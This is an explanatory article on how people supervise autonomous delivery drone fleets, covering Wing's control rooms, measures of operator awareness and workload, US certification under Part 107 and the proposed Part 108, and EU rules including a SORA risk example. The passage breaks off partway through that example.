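# Human supervision of autonomous drone fleets: operator certification, training and real-time displays

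## What the supervisor of an autonomous drone fleet does

An autonomous drone fleet is a group of uncrewed aircraft that plan and fly their own routes while one person or a small team monitors them all from a control room. Parcel and food delivery is the most visible civil use. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had completed more than 750,000 deliveries by March 2026, according to CNA's *Alphabet's Wing to start drone delivery in San Francisco Bay Area*. Nobody steers these aircraft in normal flight. The supervisor is the person who monitors them and can step in. Wing calls its supervisors pilots in command, while Aerospace America reports that the industry increasingly uses the term "vehicle supervisor".

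The supervisor is responsible for many aircraft at once but makes very few of the decisions that keep them in the air. The safety case often includes the assumption that the supervisor will notice problems the software has missed or cannot handle.

### One delivery, from order to return

Suppose a customer near Dallas orders cold medicine from a shop that uses Wing. Software assigns the order to a drone at a "nest", a site where the aircraft wait and charge. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study of Wing's pilots, describes both the assignment and the delivery as automatic. The navigation system plans the route, and the drone flies it. The system also runs health checks, flags faults and responds to contingencies. Blanks writes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that individual flights "do not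 require human interaction".

The flight goes beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the pilot cannot see the drone directly. Aviation rules were developed for pilots who look out for other traffic, so a BVLOS operator needs another way to detect it. Some operators post observers along the route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has allowed Wing to fly without them, as AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reports. A general US rule for BVLOS flights, Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

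Part of the replacement is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B works out its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it by radio along with its identity and altitude. Anyone with a receiver can put that aircraft on a map. An aircraft without a working transmitter does not show up, which matters at low altitude. Wing says its drones usually cruise 150 to 300 feet above the ground. Most crewed aircraft have to stay above 500 feet, but helicopters, crop-spraying aircraft and powered parachutes are among the exceptions.

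The wider task is detect and avoid (DAA), which means noticing other aircraft and keeping clear of them. A machine or a person can do it, or they can share the work. According to AVweb, Wing's system first uses ADS-B to check the airspace for conflicting traffic, then relies on detect-and-avoid technology en route. Coordinating with other delivery companies' drones is a separate problem, also handled by software. In a company press release published by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), Flytrex, a competitor around Dallas, said that an automated traffic management service was handling nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month between itself and other operators.

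According to Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026), the drone cruises at up to 60 mph, hovers about 23 feet above the delivery point and lowers the box on a tether. If somebody pulls on the tether, the drone automatically releases both the tether and the package and flies home, according to an older page by X, the Alphabet research unit where Wing began. Otherwise the drone reels the tether in, flies back to a nest and lands. If it settles badly on its charging pad, a ground worker moves it.

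Research systems automate even more of the work. NASA's ICAROUS software reroutes a drone around other aircraft and forbidden areas, and its Safe2Ditch software picks an emergency landing site from a stored list, flies the drone there and lands it. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes an experimental control station connected to both programs. During a reroute, the operators' role was to observe.

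### What reaches the supervisor, and what the supervisor can order

In December 2022, Wing announced two remote operations centres, the first at its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and the second in the Dallas–Fort Worth area (Wing, 2022). When the Dallas centre opened in the suburb of Coppell, it helped manage two nests, each serving neighbourhoods within four miles, according to Dallas Innovates' *Wing’s New Remote Operations Center Is Air Traffic Control for Its Drones*. A supervisor on shift may oversee flights in Virginia or Texas.

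According to Blanks, the supervisors watch the aircraft complete their missions, monitor weather, other air traffic and the overall health of the system, and respond to alerts. They have no joystick or live camera picture. In normal duty they also talk to staff at the nests.

The supervisor gets all of this information through instruments. A pilot on board can check the instruments against the view through the window and the feel of the aircraft's motion. A remote operator has sensor data and perhaps camera feeds, and Politowicz and colleagues point out that both are prone to delays and dropouts. A frozen symbol on a map can mean that the drone is hovering or that the data link has failed, so the supervisor also needs to know the condition of the link. For three months in 2025, the FAA let Wing fly up to 50 drones per pilot inside restricted-access areas, but not for home delivery. The FAA's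 *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) required the control station to show link strength, satellite-navigation condition and battery condition alongside position, altitude and speed. It also required audible or visible alerts for a lost link or a breach of the flight boundary, and automated emergency actions such as returning home or holding position.

The list of commands is much shorter than the list of things to watch. In the system that Adams and colleagues studied, which followed Wing's procedures of late 2023 and early 2024, the supervisor can do essentially two things:

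- Pause the system, so that no further drone leaves for a delivery.
- Issue a "land now" command, which happens very rarely.

When the supervisor pauses operations, drones already in the air finish their deliveries, return to a nest and land, while new orders wait in a queue until the supervisor resumes operations. Wing says its average flight lasts five minutes or less, so its drones should all be down within minutes. The software steers drones around helicopters, and the supervisor cannot do this with either command.

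The supervisor's skill lies almost entirely in judging when to act, which includes holding back when no action is needed. When an intervention is needed, it has to be the right one and come in time. In one simulator scenario, a crewed aircraft appears on the traffic map near the drones. The supervisor has to spot it, track its position relative to the fleet and decide whether to respond. The researchers designed this encounter so that the right response was to keep watching and leave the system running. In another scenario, a new weather report shows high winds or low cloud, and the supervisor should pause operations. A supervisor who paused for every aircraft on the map would pass the weather scenario but fail the traffic one, and would needlessly ground a delivery business several times a day.

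The supervisor's role at Flytrex differs from the one at Wing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of a Flytrex pilot who watches up to ten drones at his busiest. He is trained to take over an aircraft if necessary. He recalled one flight where the wind picked up seconds after take-off and he intervened to bring the drone back safely. Intervening on one aircraft is more precise than pausing all departures, but it requires the supervisor to know which drone is in trouble and what is happening to it.

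### Piloting, supervising, commanding a swarm, sharing a fleet

People use "controlling drones" for several quite different kinds of work, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

In direct piloting, a person controls the aircraft's movements, typically with sticks, and corrects its path from moment to moment. This takes nearly continuous attention, so one pilot normally flies one aircraft.

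In supervisory control, the aircraft flies itself toward a goal while a person monitors it and sometimes changes the goal or stops the flight. This can involve just one aircraft. The NASA operators who tried out the MPATH control station in 2021 and 2022 each had a single drone, and they loaded its flight plan, launched it, watched it fly and reroute itself, and landed it. Once flights need no routine input, one person can supervise several aircraft, which is called a 1:N operation. A proposed concept for Wing's Hummingbird drone, described in an FAA notice, went up to 20 aircraft for one pilot.

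The operator of a swarm gives an order to the whole group, such as "search these buildings", and software divides the work among the vehicles, which coordinate with one another. The operator may not know or care which drone searches which building. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes a single supervisor with more than 100 ground and aerial robots. ASSURE, a university research alliance that works for the FAA, calls the tasks of delivery drones "loosely coupled" because each vehicle does an independent job. Some commands to a delivery fleet still resemble swarm commands, such as Wing's pause command, which acts on every departure at once. But each drone has its own parcel and address, and can have its own problem.

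In an m:N operation, m people share responsibility for N aircraft; Politowicz and colleagues describe this as few humans operating many vehicles. Three people with 60 drones might each keep a fixed 20, or they might pass aircraft among themselves as the work shifts. Both arrangements average 20 drones per person, but under the second the team has to know at every moment who is responsible for which aircraft, and each transfer, or handover, requires the receiving person to catch up on a flight that someone else was watching. According to its abstract, NASA's *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* examines a shift from one operator with one aircraft to several operators who manage several aircraft together, and whether automation can help them manage their workload. Commercial UAV News reports that a NASA-sponsored working group that started with the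 m:N ratio now also considers traffic density, the area under watch and the operator's exact role.

### What it means to be aware of a fleet

Most research on supervisors uses the term situation awareness (SA). The field still uses the three-level definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley.

Level 1 is perception. The supervisor sees on the traffic map that a helicopter is two miles east of a nest, heading west at 120 mph and descending.

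Level 2 is comprehension. The supervisor understands that the helicopter's course crosses the route six drones are flying and that its descent will bring it into their altitude band.

Level 3 is prediction. At that speed the helicopter covers two miles in a minute, so the supervisor expects a conflict in about that time and can judge which drones will have cleared the route by then.

The levels build on each other, and each can fail separately. A supervisor may never look at the helicopter, may see it but mistake it for routine traffic, or may recognize the conflict but misjudge the time left. These failures need different remedies, since a louder alert helps a supervisor who hasn't looked at the helicopter but does little for one who has misjudged the time.

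Automation makes it harder to stay aware of what an aircraft is doing. A pilot who flies by hand learns the aircraft's state by flying it, but a person who only watches doesn't get that continuous feedback and has little reason to check any particular detail. As a result, they may lose both awareness and readiness to act. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It is most serious when the supervisor has to intervene, because they must work out what the system has been doing before deciding how to respond.

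Supervisors of large fleets usually manage by exception, which means they leave the aircraft alone until the system raises an alert, then attend to the one in trouble. This saves attention, and it is hard to see what else would work with dozens of drones. But a supervisor who relies only on alerts will miss any problem the software fails to detect. Wing's supervisors leave individual flights to the automated system and respond to its alerts, but they also monitor weather and traffic themselves.

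### How researchers measure awareness and workload

The most direct way to measure a supervisor's situation awareness is to test it. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also developed, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the display and asks questions such as where the nearest crewed aircraft is, which drone has the lowest battery, and whether any drone will have to divert in the next two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. The score is objective, but the method needs a simulation that can stop, and it depends on memory. A supervisor who does not remember a battery level, because a glance at the display would normally show it, is still marked wrong.

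Researchers can ask real-time questions without freezing the task or hiding the display. They record whether each answer is right and often how long it takes. Adams and colleagues asked Wing's pilots three such questions in every ten-minute task. To test comprehension, they asked which nearby aircraft seemed the most erratic. To test prediction, they asked two questions about whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change within the next few minutes. The drawback is that asking about erratic aircraft prompts people to look for them, so the measurement can produce some of the awareness it is supposed to detect.

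The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves, usually after the task. The common version has ten items on seven-point scales. Three concern the demand on attention (how unstable or complex the situation was), four concern the supply of attention (such as alertness and spare capacity), and three concern understanding. The score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

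A supervisor with 15 points for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. The score can rise without any gain in understanding, for example when a quieter shift lowers demand.

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six rating scales, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also picks which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the total score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many studies use an unweighted average instead. The Bedford scale, which was developed through work with British test pilots, uses a short decision tree to reach a rating from 1 to 10. It asks whether the person could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable,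 and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The rating depends on spare capacity, meaning how much attention the person had left for anything else.

Body sensors can be used to estimate workload without asking supervisors to rate it. Adams and colleagues fitted pilots with a chest strap for heart rate and breathing, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and forearm bands that record muscle activity, and put a noise meter on the table. An algorithm turned the signals into workload estimates from 0 to 100, with scores under 20 classed as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. The pilots also rated seven kinds of workload, from cognitive to tactile, on a scale of 1 to 7 twice in each task. Sensors run continuously without interrupting anyone, but their signals are ambiguous, since pupils widen in dim light as well as under mental effort. An eye tracker can also show that a supervisor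 looked at the weather report without showing whether the supervisor took in the information.

Self-rated and tested awareness can disagree because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. A supervisor who misses the change to high winds feels that demand is low and understanding is complete, so the SART score is high, but a SAGAT question about wind speed would reveal the gap. Conversely, a supervisor in the middle of two traffic encounters may feel barely in control and give a poor self-rating, yet answer every question about the two aircraft correctly. Self-ratings are still useful because confidence affects whether a supervisor steps in or waits, but a rise in confidence without a rise in tested awareness is not obviously an improvement and could well be a hazard with a fleet.

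## What United States rules require of the people in charge

US law has no licence for supervising a fleet of drones. Companies that run fleets combine the Part 107 remote pilot certificate, which covers flying a single small drone within sight, with waivers, exemptions and air carrier approvals. The proposed Part 108 would replace most of this arrangement for flights beyond visual line of sight and would not require an individual licence. The company would have to make sure that whoever supervises the fleet is competent, and the FAA would hold it responsible if they weren't.

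### The Part 107 certificate

Part 107 of the aviation regulations covers drones under 55 pounds flown for work. According to *Task B. Operating Rules*, a university training text from MTSU, every flight has a remote pilot in command (PIC), who is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. The FAA requires the PIC to hold a certificate.

The certificate isn't hard to get. Applicants must be at least 16, must be able to read, speak, write and understand English, and must know of no physical or mental condition that would make it unsafe for them to fly, but they don't need a medical examination. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks their background. The main hurdle is a two-hour test of 60 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 70%. It covers subjects such as the regulations, airspace, weather, radio and emergency procedures, and the effects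 of drugs and alcohol. People who already hold a licence for crewed aircraft and have a current flight review can take an online course instead. Certificate holders must then complete a free online refresher every 24 calendar months.

No examiner watches the applicant fly. CFI Notebook's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* mentions only the knowledge test, which a person could pass without ever touching a drone. That is probably reasonable for a small aircraft that stays in its pilot's sight, but it is weak evidence that somebody can supervise a fleet. The questions on weather and airspace are relevant to the job, since Wing's supervisors read weather reports and a traffic map. But the syllabus doesn't cover finding the one drone in trouble among thirty, or telling a hovering aircraft from a failed data link.

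The same regulations forbid one person to run a fleet. Under section 107.35 of the FAA's rules, a person may not operate the controls, act as remote pilot in command, or serve as visual observer (someone who helps the pilot watch for other traffic) for more than one drone at the same time. Without special permission, a company with 50 drones in the air needs 50 certificated pilots, which defeats the purpose of automating them.

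Part 107 lets people without a certificate fly if a remote PIC supervises them directly and can take direct control at once, according to the drone law firm Rupprecht Law. These conditions show that the FAA had in mind two people standing in a field, where one can grab the controller from the other. They are hard to apply to a Wing control room because nobody there has a joystick.

### How fleets get permission today

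The FAA can waive some Part 107 rules, including the one-aircraft limit and the line-of-sight requirement. The FAA's *Section 4. Airspace Access for UAS* defines a waiver as an official document that approves flights outside a rule's limits, and the applicant must show that the flights will still be safe by some other method. For the one-aircraft limit, the applicant explains what will replace a pilot's undivided attention by describing how the software keeps the drones apart and inside their boundary, how the pilot will find out that one has failed, and what the pilot can then do about it. Wing's three-month waiver of 2025 came with conditions of this kind.

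Drone light shows also operate under waivers. One pilot launches hundreds of aircraft that follow a programmed choreography. The operator needs a waiver of the one-aircraft limit and usually of the rule on anti-collision lights at night, but not of the line-of-sight rule, because the drones stay in view. The person in charge typically decides only whether to start and whether to abort, and doesn't correct individual aircraft. A convincing application therefore depends heavily on the flight boundary, the distance to the audience and what the drones do when something fails.

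Delivery companies can't rely on waivers alone, because the FAA is not allowed to waive the line-of-sight rule for anyone who carries other people's goods for pay. A company like Wing needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines. In April 2019, Wing became the first drone company to get one. Many of these rules are written for aircraft with a pilot on board, such as those requiring documents in the cockpit. The company petitions for exemptions from the rules that don't fit, and must explain why each exemption would be in the public interest and would not reduce safety.

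Supervisors of delivery fleets today work under Part 135, which demands much more of people than Part 107. A standard carrier must name qualified managers, including a director of operations and a chief pilot. It must run an FAA-approved training programme and regularly test its pilots' knowledge and check their competence, unless an exemption changes the terms. FAA staff review the manuals and observe operations before the carrier gets its certificate. For parcel delivery, Part 135 is therefore a more relevant comparison for the new proposal than Part 107 or airline practice, which critics usually use.

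Under these arrangements, each approval fits one company's operation, so the next applicant starts more or less from scratch. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator that has to manage 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork has limited the scale of operations and slowed innovation. NBAA, the business aviation lobby, describes the same problem in *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025).

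### The proposal to replace them

The FAA published its proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025. It takes up 180 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A 2024 law had given the agency four months to publish the proposal, so it was almost eleven months late. The same law requires the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. Ryan reports that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026. This section describes the personnel rules in the proposal, and the final text may differ.

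A company could operate under Part 108 with either a permit or an operating certificate. Permits would cover lower-risk work, and the FAA could issue them promptly. Certificates would cover operations that carry more risk because of the size, weight or speed of the aircraft or the size of the fleet. The FAA says in its fact sheet that it would review certificate applications thoroughly and supervise the holders more closely. Certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. According to Pilot Institute, a permit would last 24 months, and a company would need a certificate to fly within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people.

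Each permit covers one kind of work and caps the number of aircraft that can be active at once. These are the caps and weight limits as Pilot Institute lists them:

| Permit | Aircraft active at once | Maximum weight |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response under a government contract | 25 | 110 lb |
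| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Flight tests | No cap | 1,320 lb |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb |

The drone news site DroneLife (2025) gives a limit of 25 drones for agriculture. Every figure in the table limits the size of a company's fleet, not the number of drones one person may watch. A delivery company could fly 100 drones at once under the lighter of the two approvals.

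Existing waivers and exemptions would expire. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary of the proposal, Nilsson (2025) expects their holders to move to Part 108 after a transition period that the FAA would set. Part 107 would still cover flights within sight, but DroneLife notes that operators could no longer use it to fly beyond line of sight. In *Part 108*, the training company Drone U finds the proposal unclear about current waiver holders and wants the FAA to give them credit for their existing records.

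### The operations supervisor and the flight coordinator

Part 108 has no remote pilot in command. It splits that person's duties between two new roles, and the titles are easy to misread.

Under the proposal, the operations supervisor has final authority over the safety and security of all the company's drones. The wording, as Pilot Institute quotes it, closely follows Part 107's description of the remote PIC but extends it from one flight to the whole operation. The supervisor is a manager who makes sure that the company follows the rules and that its staff have the training they need, and does not deal with the aircraft directly.

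The flight coordinator watches the flights and steps in. Wing's pilots in command would presumably become flight coordinators. Pilot Institute describes the role as "tactical oversight" and compares it to a traditional pilot in command's, but with much less control over the aircraft. The proposal calls for "simplified user interaction", meaning the aircraft must keep itself stable and under control in normal and abnormal conditions without relying on a person's piloting skill. The coordinator chooses from a few high-level commands, as Wing's supervisors already do.

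Neither role requires an FAA airman certificate. An operations supervisor would qualify through training, experience or expertise that the company judged sufficient. Nilsson adds that the supervisor must fully understand the regulations, the company's policies and the requirements of the particular aircraft. A flight coordinator would need at least five hours of experience operating the specific make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. To stay current, the coordinator would need five hours on that model every 12 calendar months.

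This improves on Part 107 in one respect, because Part 107 requires no experience. In five supervised hours with the actual system, a coordinator learns things that a multiple-choice test can't cover. But Wing's flights last about five minutes, so five hours would cover 60 consecutive flights, or many more with a fleet in the air, and quite possibly none would need an intervention. A new coordinator could meet the requirement without ever having seen an emergency, unless the company stages one in a simulator.

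It is less clear when a company needs a flight coordinator. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the proposal as requiring an operations supervisor in every company and flight coordinators "as needed". The FAA's fact sheet describes both as required positions, under a heading about certified operators. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, an industry article based on interviews with experts, reports the complaint that the draft treats human oversight inconsistently. The draft would let a single supervisor oversee a highly automated fleet in some situations, for instance after the system has passed a particular validation check or when there is a designated flight coordinator. If "as needed" is right, a company with sufficiently automated drones might argue that it needs nobody to watch them in real time. Without anyone watching, its safety case could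 not rely on a person noticing trouble.

### Who limits the number of aircraft per coordinator

The proposal sets no universal ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. According to Nilsson, section 108.210(b) would forbid flight coordinators from managing more aircraft than they can handle safely in both normal flight and emergencies, as judged by FAA-approved standards. The ratio would first appear in the manufacturer's manual, which Pilot Institute says must state it. The company would then have to staff its control room to match that ratio. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

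The limit in the manufacturer's manual would determine how many coordinators a company needs. A delivery company with 100 drones in the air under a permit would need five coordinators on shift if the limit were 20 aircraft per coordinator, two if it were 50, and one if it were 100. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to claim a high limit, because a drone that needs fewer staff is worth more to the buyer. Wing designs and flies its own aircraft, so it would both write the limit and save money if the limit were high.

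There is still a good argument for starting with the manufacturer, because it knows how often its aircraft raise alerts, how long a person takes to deal with one and what the aircraft does if nobody responds. A fixed federal number would be too low for some systems and too high for others, and would soon be out of date. The manufacturer would also have to submit its means of compliance to the FAA for review before the aircraft could fly under Part 108. Whether that review is an effective safeguard depends on what evidence the FAA demands for a claimed ratio. A trial with ordinary staff and realistic failures would show more than a bench test of the software about how a tired coordinator handles two alerts at once.

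### Training, working hours, records and security checks

All operations staff would need up-to-date training on the regulations, the limits of the aircraft, the equipment it needs and the rules for flying over people or in controlled airspace. People who accept, pack or load parcels would also train every 24 months in recognizing hazardous materials, and agricultural crews would also learn to handle the chemicals they spray. Certificate holders would have to designate someone responsible for keeping staff trained.

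The company would decide how to teach most of this. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* says operators would define their own training obligations, with no universal FAA certification. One company might have coordinators spend weeks in a simulator handling drone failures and bad weather, while another might have them sit through slides and log five uneventful hours. Both approaches could be legal, at least under a permit. The FAA would look more closely at certificate holders' training programmes.

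Staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. They would get 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These rules would limit the working day but not how much of it a coordinator spends watching a fleet display, so a 14-hour shift of monitoring would be legal. That seems a poor idea, because people readily lose track of automation that they only watch.

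Operators would report aggregate flight data to the FAA every month and the registration and serial numbers of their drones every year. They would have ten days to report safety events and emergency deviations from the rules, and 96 hours to report security incidents. Manufacturers would keep flight data for at least two years. If the reports include the coordinator's actions as well as the aircraft's, they could show how often coordinators intervene and what happens afterwards. Nobody outside the companies can currently see this on any scale.

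Some commenters wanted the reporting organized differently. DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute objected to basing the duties on a company's level of activity instead of its risk. Pilot Institute preferred Canada's approach, in which operators report incidents to the manufacturers, who compile annual safety reports for the regulator. It also suggested adding voluntary reports to a system that NASA already runs. Consolidated reports would be less work and might reveal faults common to many fleets, but they would reach the regulator later, and the manufacturers compiling them would have an interest in how their products look. The NBAA (2025) also objected to paperwork, calling it untenable to register every airframe individually when some operators have thousands registered at a time and replace them quickly.

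Under Part 108, the TSA would run a security threat assessment on operations supervisors and flight coordinators. Pilot Institute says all other operations personnel would also need TSA approval, while the law firm DLA Piper (2025) mentions only certain personnel. Part 107 applicants already undergo a TSA check, but they must also take a knowledge test. Part 108 would instead leave it to employers to determine whether flight coordinators understand airspace.

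### Company responsibility or a licensed individual

The FAA starts its reasoning from the premise that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and will keep shrinking. It adds, in the part of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), that the industry now relies on technology rather than human intervention for safety.

This is a fair description of a fleet like Wing's. If the avoidance software fails, it makes little sense to hold the person in the control room directly responsible for a manoeuvre they could not have made. The company chose the software, set the number of drones per person and decided how many people would be on duty. It can also fix the problem, which penalizing one employee would not do. For these reasons, AUVSI supports moving responsibility to the approval holder, with FAA oversight as the backstop. Drone U also prefers authorizing organizations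 to certifying each pilot, though it wants credentials for the two new roles.

The FAA doesn't respond to comments until it publishes a final rule, so the replies to the objections come from the proposal's supporters or follow from its design.

Pilot Institute objects mainly that the personnel rules would not require flight coordinators to hold a certificate. It compares them with airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Dispatchers need a federal certificate and 200 hours of training at an FAA-approved facility, even though all their flights have licensed pilots on board. A flight coordinator would need five hours of training and may be the only person watching an aircraft. The natural reply is that the work is different, because a parcel drone carries no passengers and manages its own flight. A coordinator with two or three commands also has less to learn than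 a dispatcher who has to work out fuel, weather and alternate airports for an airliner. Training on one particular system may also prepare people better than a general course.

This reply justifies a shorter and more specialized course than the dispatcher's, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside the company should test the people who complete it. The FAA could make the company responsible for the fleet and still require coordinators to pass an independent examination. Airlines already work this way, since an airline holds an operating certificate and answers for its operation, while its pilots and dispatchers hold their own certificates. The existing Part 107 test would be the cheap option, since Flying's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026) reports over 480,000 certificated remote pilots. But it would show only that a coordinator knows the airspace and the rules.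 A practical test on a fleet simulator would be closer to the job but more expensive, particularly if every manufacturer's console needs its own version.

A licence gives its holder some independence, which the company model could weaken. Under Part 107, a remote PIC who thinks the weather is too bad has the final say over that flight. Under Part 108, final authority would belong to the operations supervisor, a manager whose employer loses money whenever the fleet stops. A coordinator would have no certificate to lose, and so one less reason to refuse a doubtful instruction. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, wants clearer language in the rule and stricter accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. Supporters of the company model can answer that a good safety management system protects employees who stop flights. But the FAA's fact sheet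 lists that system as a requirement for certificates, so a company with 100 delivery drones on a permit might not have to set one up.

Pilots who fly simple missions by hand complain that Part 108 requires too much organization. A counter-proposal on DroneXL (2025) would let a remote pilot in command fly low-risk missions beyond line of sight with the aircraft people already use under Part 107. The crew would be the pilot and, where useful, visual observers the pilot has trained, with no operations supervisor or flight coordinator. This makes a lot of sense for one person inspecting a roof or a field with one drone, because the pilot controls the flight and accountability is clear. The argument against it is that Part 108 as proposed gets its safety from aircraft that don't depend on piloting skill, and a hand-flown drone lacks that protection when the pilot can no longer see what it is doing.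 Even if the FAA accepted the counter-proposal, it would not settle the rules for fleets, because nobody flies 50 drones by hand.

Drone U also asks the FAA to keep a manual override for pilots or supervisors when conditions deteriorate. The case of the Flytrex pilot who brought a drone back in rising wind supports this. But a person who takes the controls of one aircraft stops watching the others, and someone who hasn't flown by hand for months may make matters worse. The coordinator can avoid these problems by sending a command such as "return" or "land", provided that the automation can still carry it out. The decision is harder if the automation itself fails, because the choice may then be between an unpractised human pilot and no pilot.

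AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first round of public comments concerned right of way, rather than the rules for the people in charge. The FAA took further comments on right of way and on electronic tracking devices until 11 February 2026. Today a drone has to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal it would still give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, and to all aircraft using an airport, flying in the busier kinds of controlled airspace or passing over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere at low altitude, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to yield to the drone. Associations of private and airline pilots fear that this raises the risk to people in crewed aircraft, as Daleo reports for Flying.

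This dispute affects flight coordinators because their traffic map mostly shows aircraft that broadcast their position, so the aircraft that would have to yield are largely the ones a coordinator can't see. The pilot of a low-flying helicopter that isn't broadcasting, for example, would have to spot a small drone and get out of its way. Drones would need to detect and avoid non-broadcasting aircraft automatically only over the most crowded areas. Some in the industry have proposed a cheap portable transmitter for crewed aircraft without built-in equipment. That would put more traffic on the coordinator's map, but only if pilots buy the devices and switch them on. Ryan notes that a later report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

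## What Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries require

The European Union has no licence for supervising a fleet either. But unlike the proposed Part 108, its rules keep a remote pilot in charge of flights. The competence that pilot must demonstrate depends on how much harm the flight could cause. The main rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which has applied since 2021. National aviation authorities enforce it and approve operations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the guidance that most applicants follow.

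### Open, specific and certified flights

The open category covers low-risk flights that need no approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and remain in the pilot's sight. For all but the lightest drones, the pilot must take an online course and score at least 75% on a test of 40 multiple-choice questions. Pilots who want to fly a somewhat heavier drone close to people take a second exam, with at least 30 questions on weather, the drone's performance and how to reduce the danger to people below. They must also practise on their own and declare that they have done so, but as under Part 107, no examiner watches them fly.

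Delivery fleets can't use the open category because their drones fly out of sight. EASA's *Guidelines for UAS operations in the open and specific category* (2025), which are not binding, offer a way to calculate how far "in sight" reaches. For a fixed-wing drone, the pilot can make out its position and orientation up to

490 × the drone's largest dimension in metres + 30 metres.

A drone 1.5 metres across can therefore fly out to 765 metres. A separate limit of 30% of the ground visibility ensures the pilot can spot other aircraft in time, and the shorter distance applies. Wing's nests near Dallas serve neighbourhoods up to four miles away, more than eight times the 765 metres.

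The specific category covers most flights that are too risky for the open category. The simplest way to operate in it is under a standard scenario, a predefined set of conditions that the operator declares it will meet. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) describe one for BVLOS flights, called STS-02. The drone may fly up to 2 km from the pilot if an observer watches the airspace, or 1 km without one, over ground that the operator controls in a sparsely populated area. Pilots take a theory exam and, unlike in the open category, must also pass a practical assessment. The standard scenarios allow each pilot only one aircraft at a time, so one pilot cannot supervise a fleet under them either.

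The certified category covers flights whose risks resemble those of crewed aviation, such as those carrying passengers or dangerous goods that could seriously harm bystanders, but not ordinary parcel deliveries. In this category, authorities certify the aircraft and the operator, and license the pilot where appropriate.

A company that wants to deliver parcels over a suburb needs an individual authorisation in the specific category, which it usually gets by carrying out a risk assessment. Article 8 of the regulation lists the abilities its pilots must have, including situational awareness, workload management and, where it applies, handing over an aircraft. A fleet supervisor needs these skills, but the article sets no exam for them. The authorisation determines what the pilot has to show.

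### One supervisor and ten delivery drones under SORA

The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of regulators. EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM* explains the decision that introduced version 2.5 into the agency's guidance, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the full method. The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The applicant works out how dangerous a loss of control would be, which determines how good its crew, procedures and equipment must be and how much proof it must supply.

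Suppose a company wants one supervisor to watch ten delivery drones over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Each drone is 1.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second.

1. **Ground risk.** The drone's size and speed and the density of people below give a starting score of 6. The company subtracts one point because the drone is too light to break through a roof and most people are indoors. It subtracts another for a parachute that demonstrably softens the impact. The final score is 4.
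2. **Air risk.** SORA has four classes, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many). Suppose the authority accepts class b, where encounters are unlikely but possible. The company then needs a modest system for avoiding traffic. For flights below 500 feet, EASA expects this to mean mostly a rapid descent to a height where crewed aircraft don't fly.
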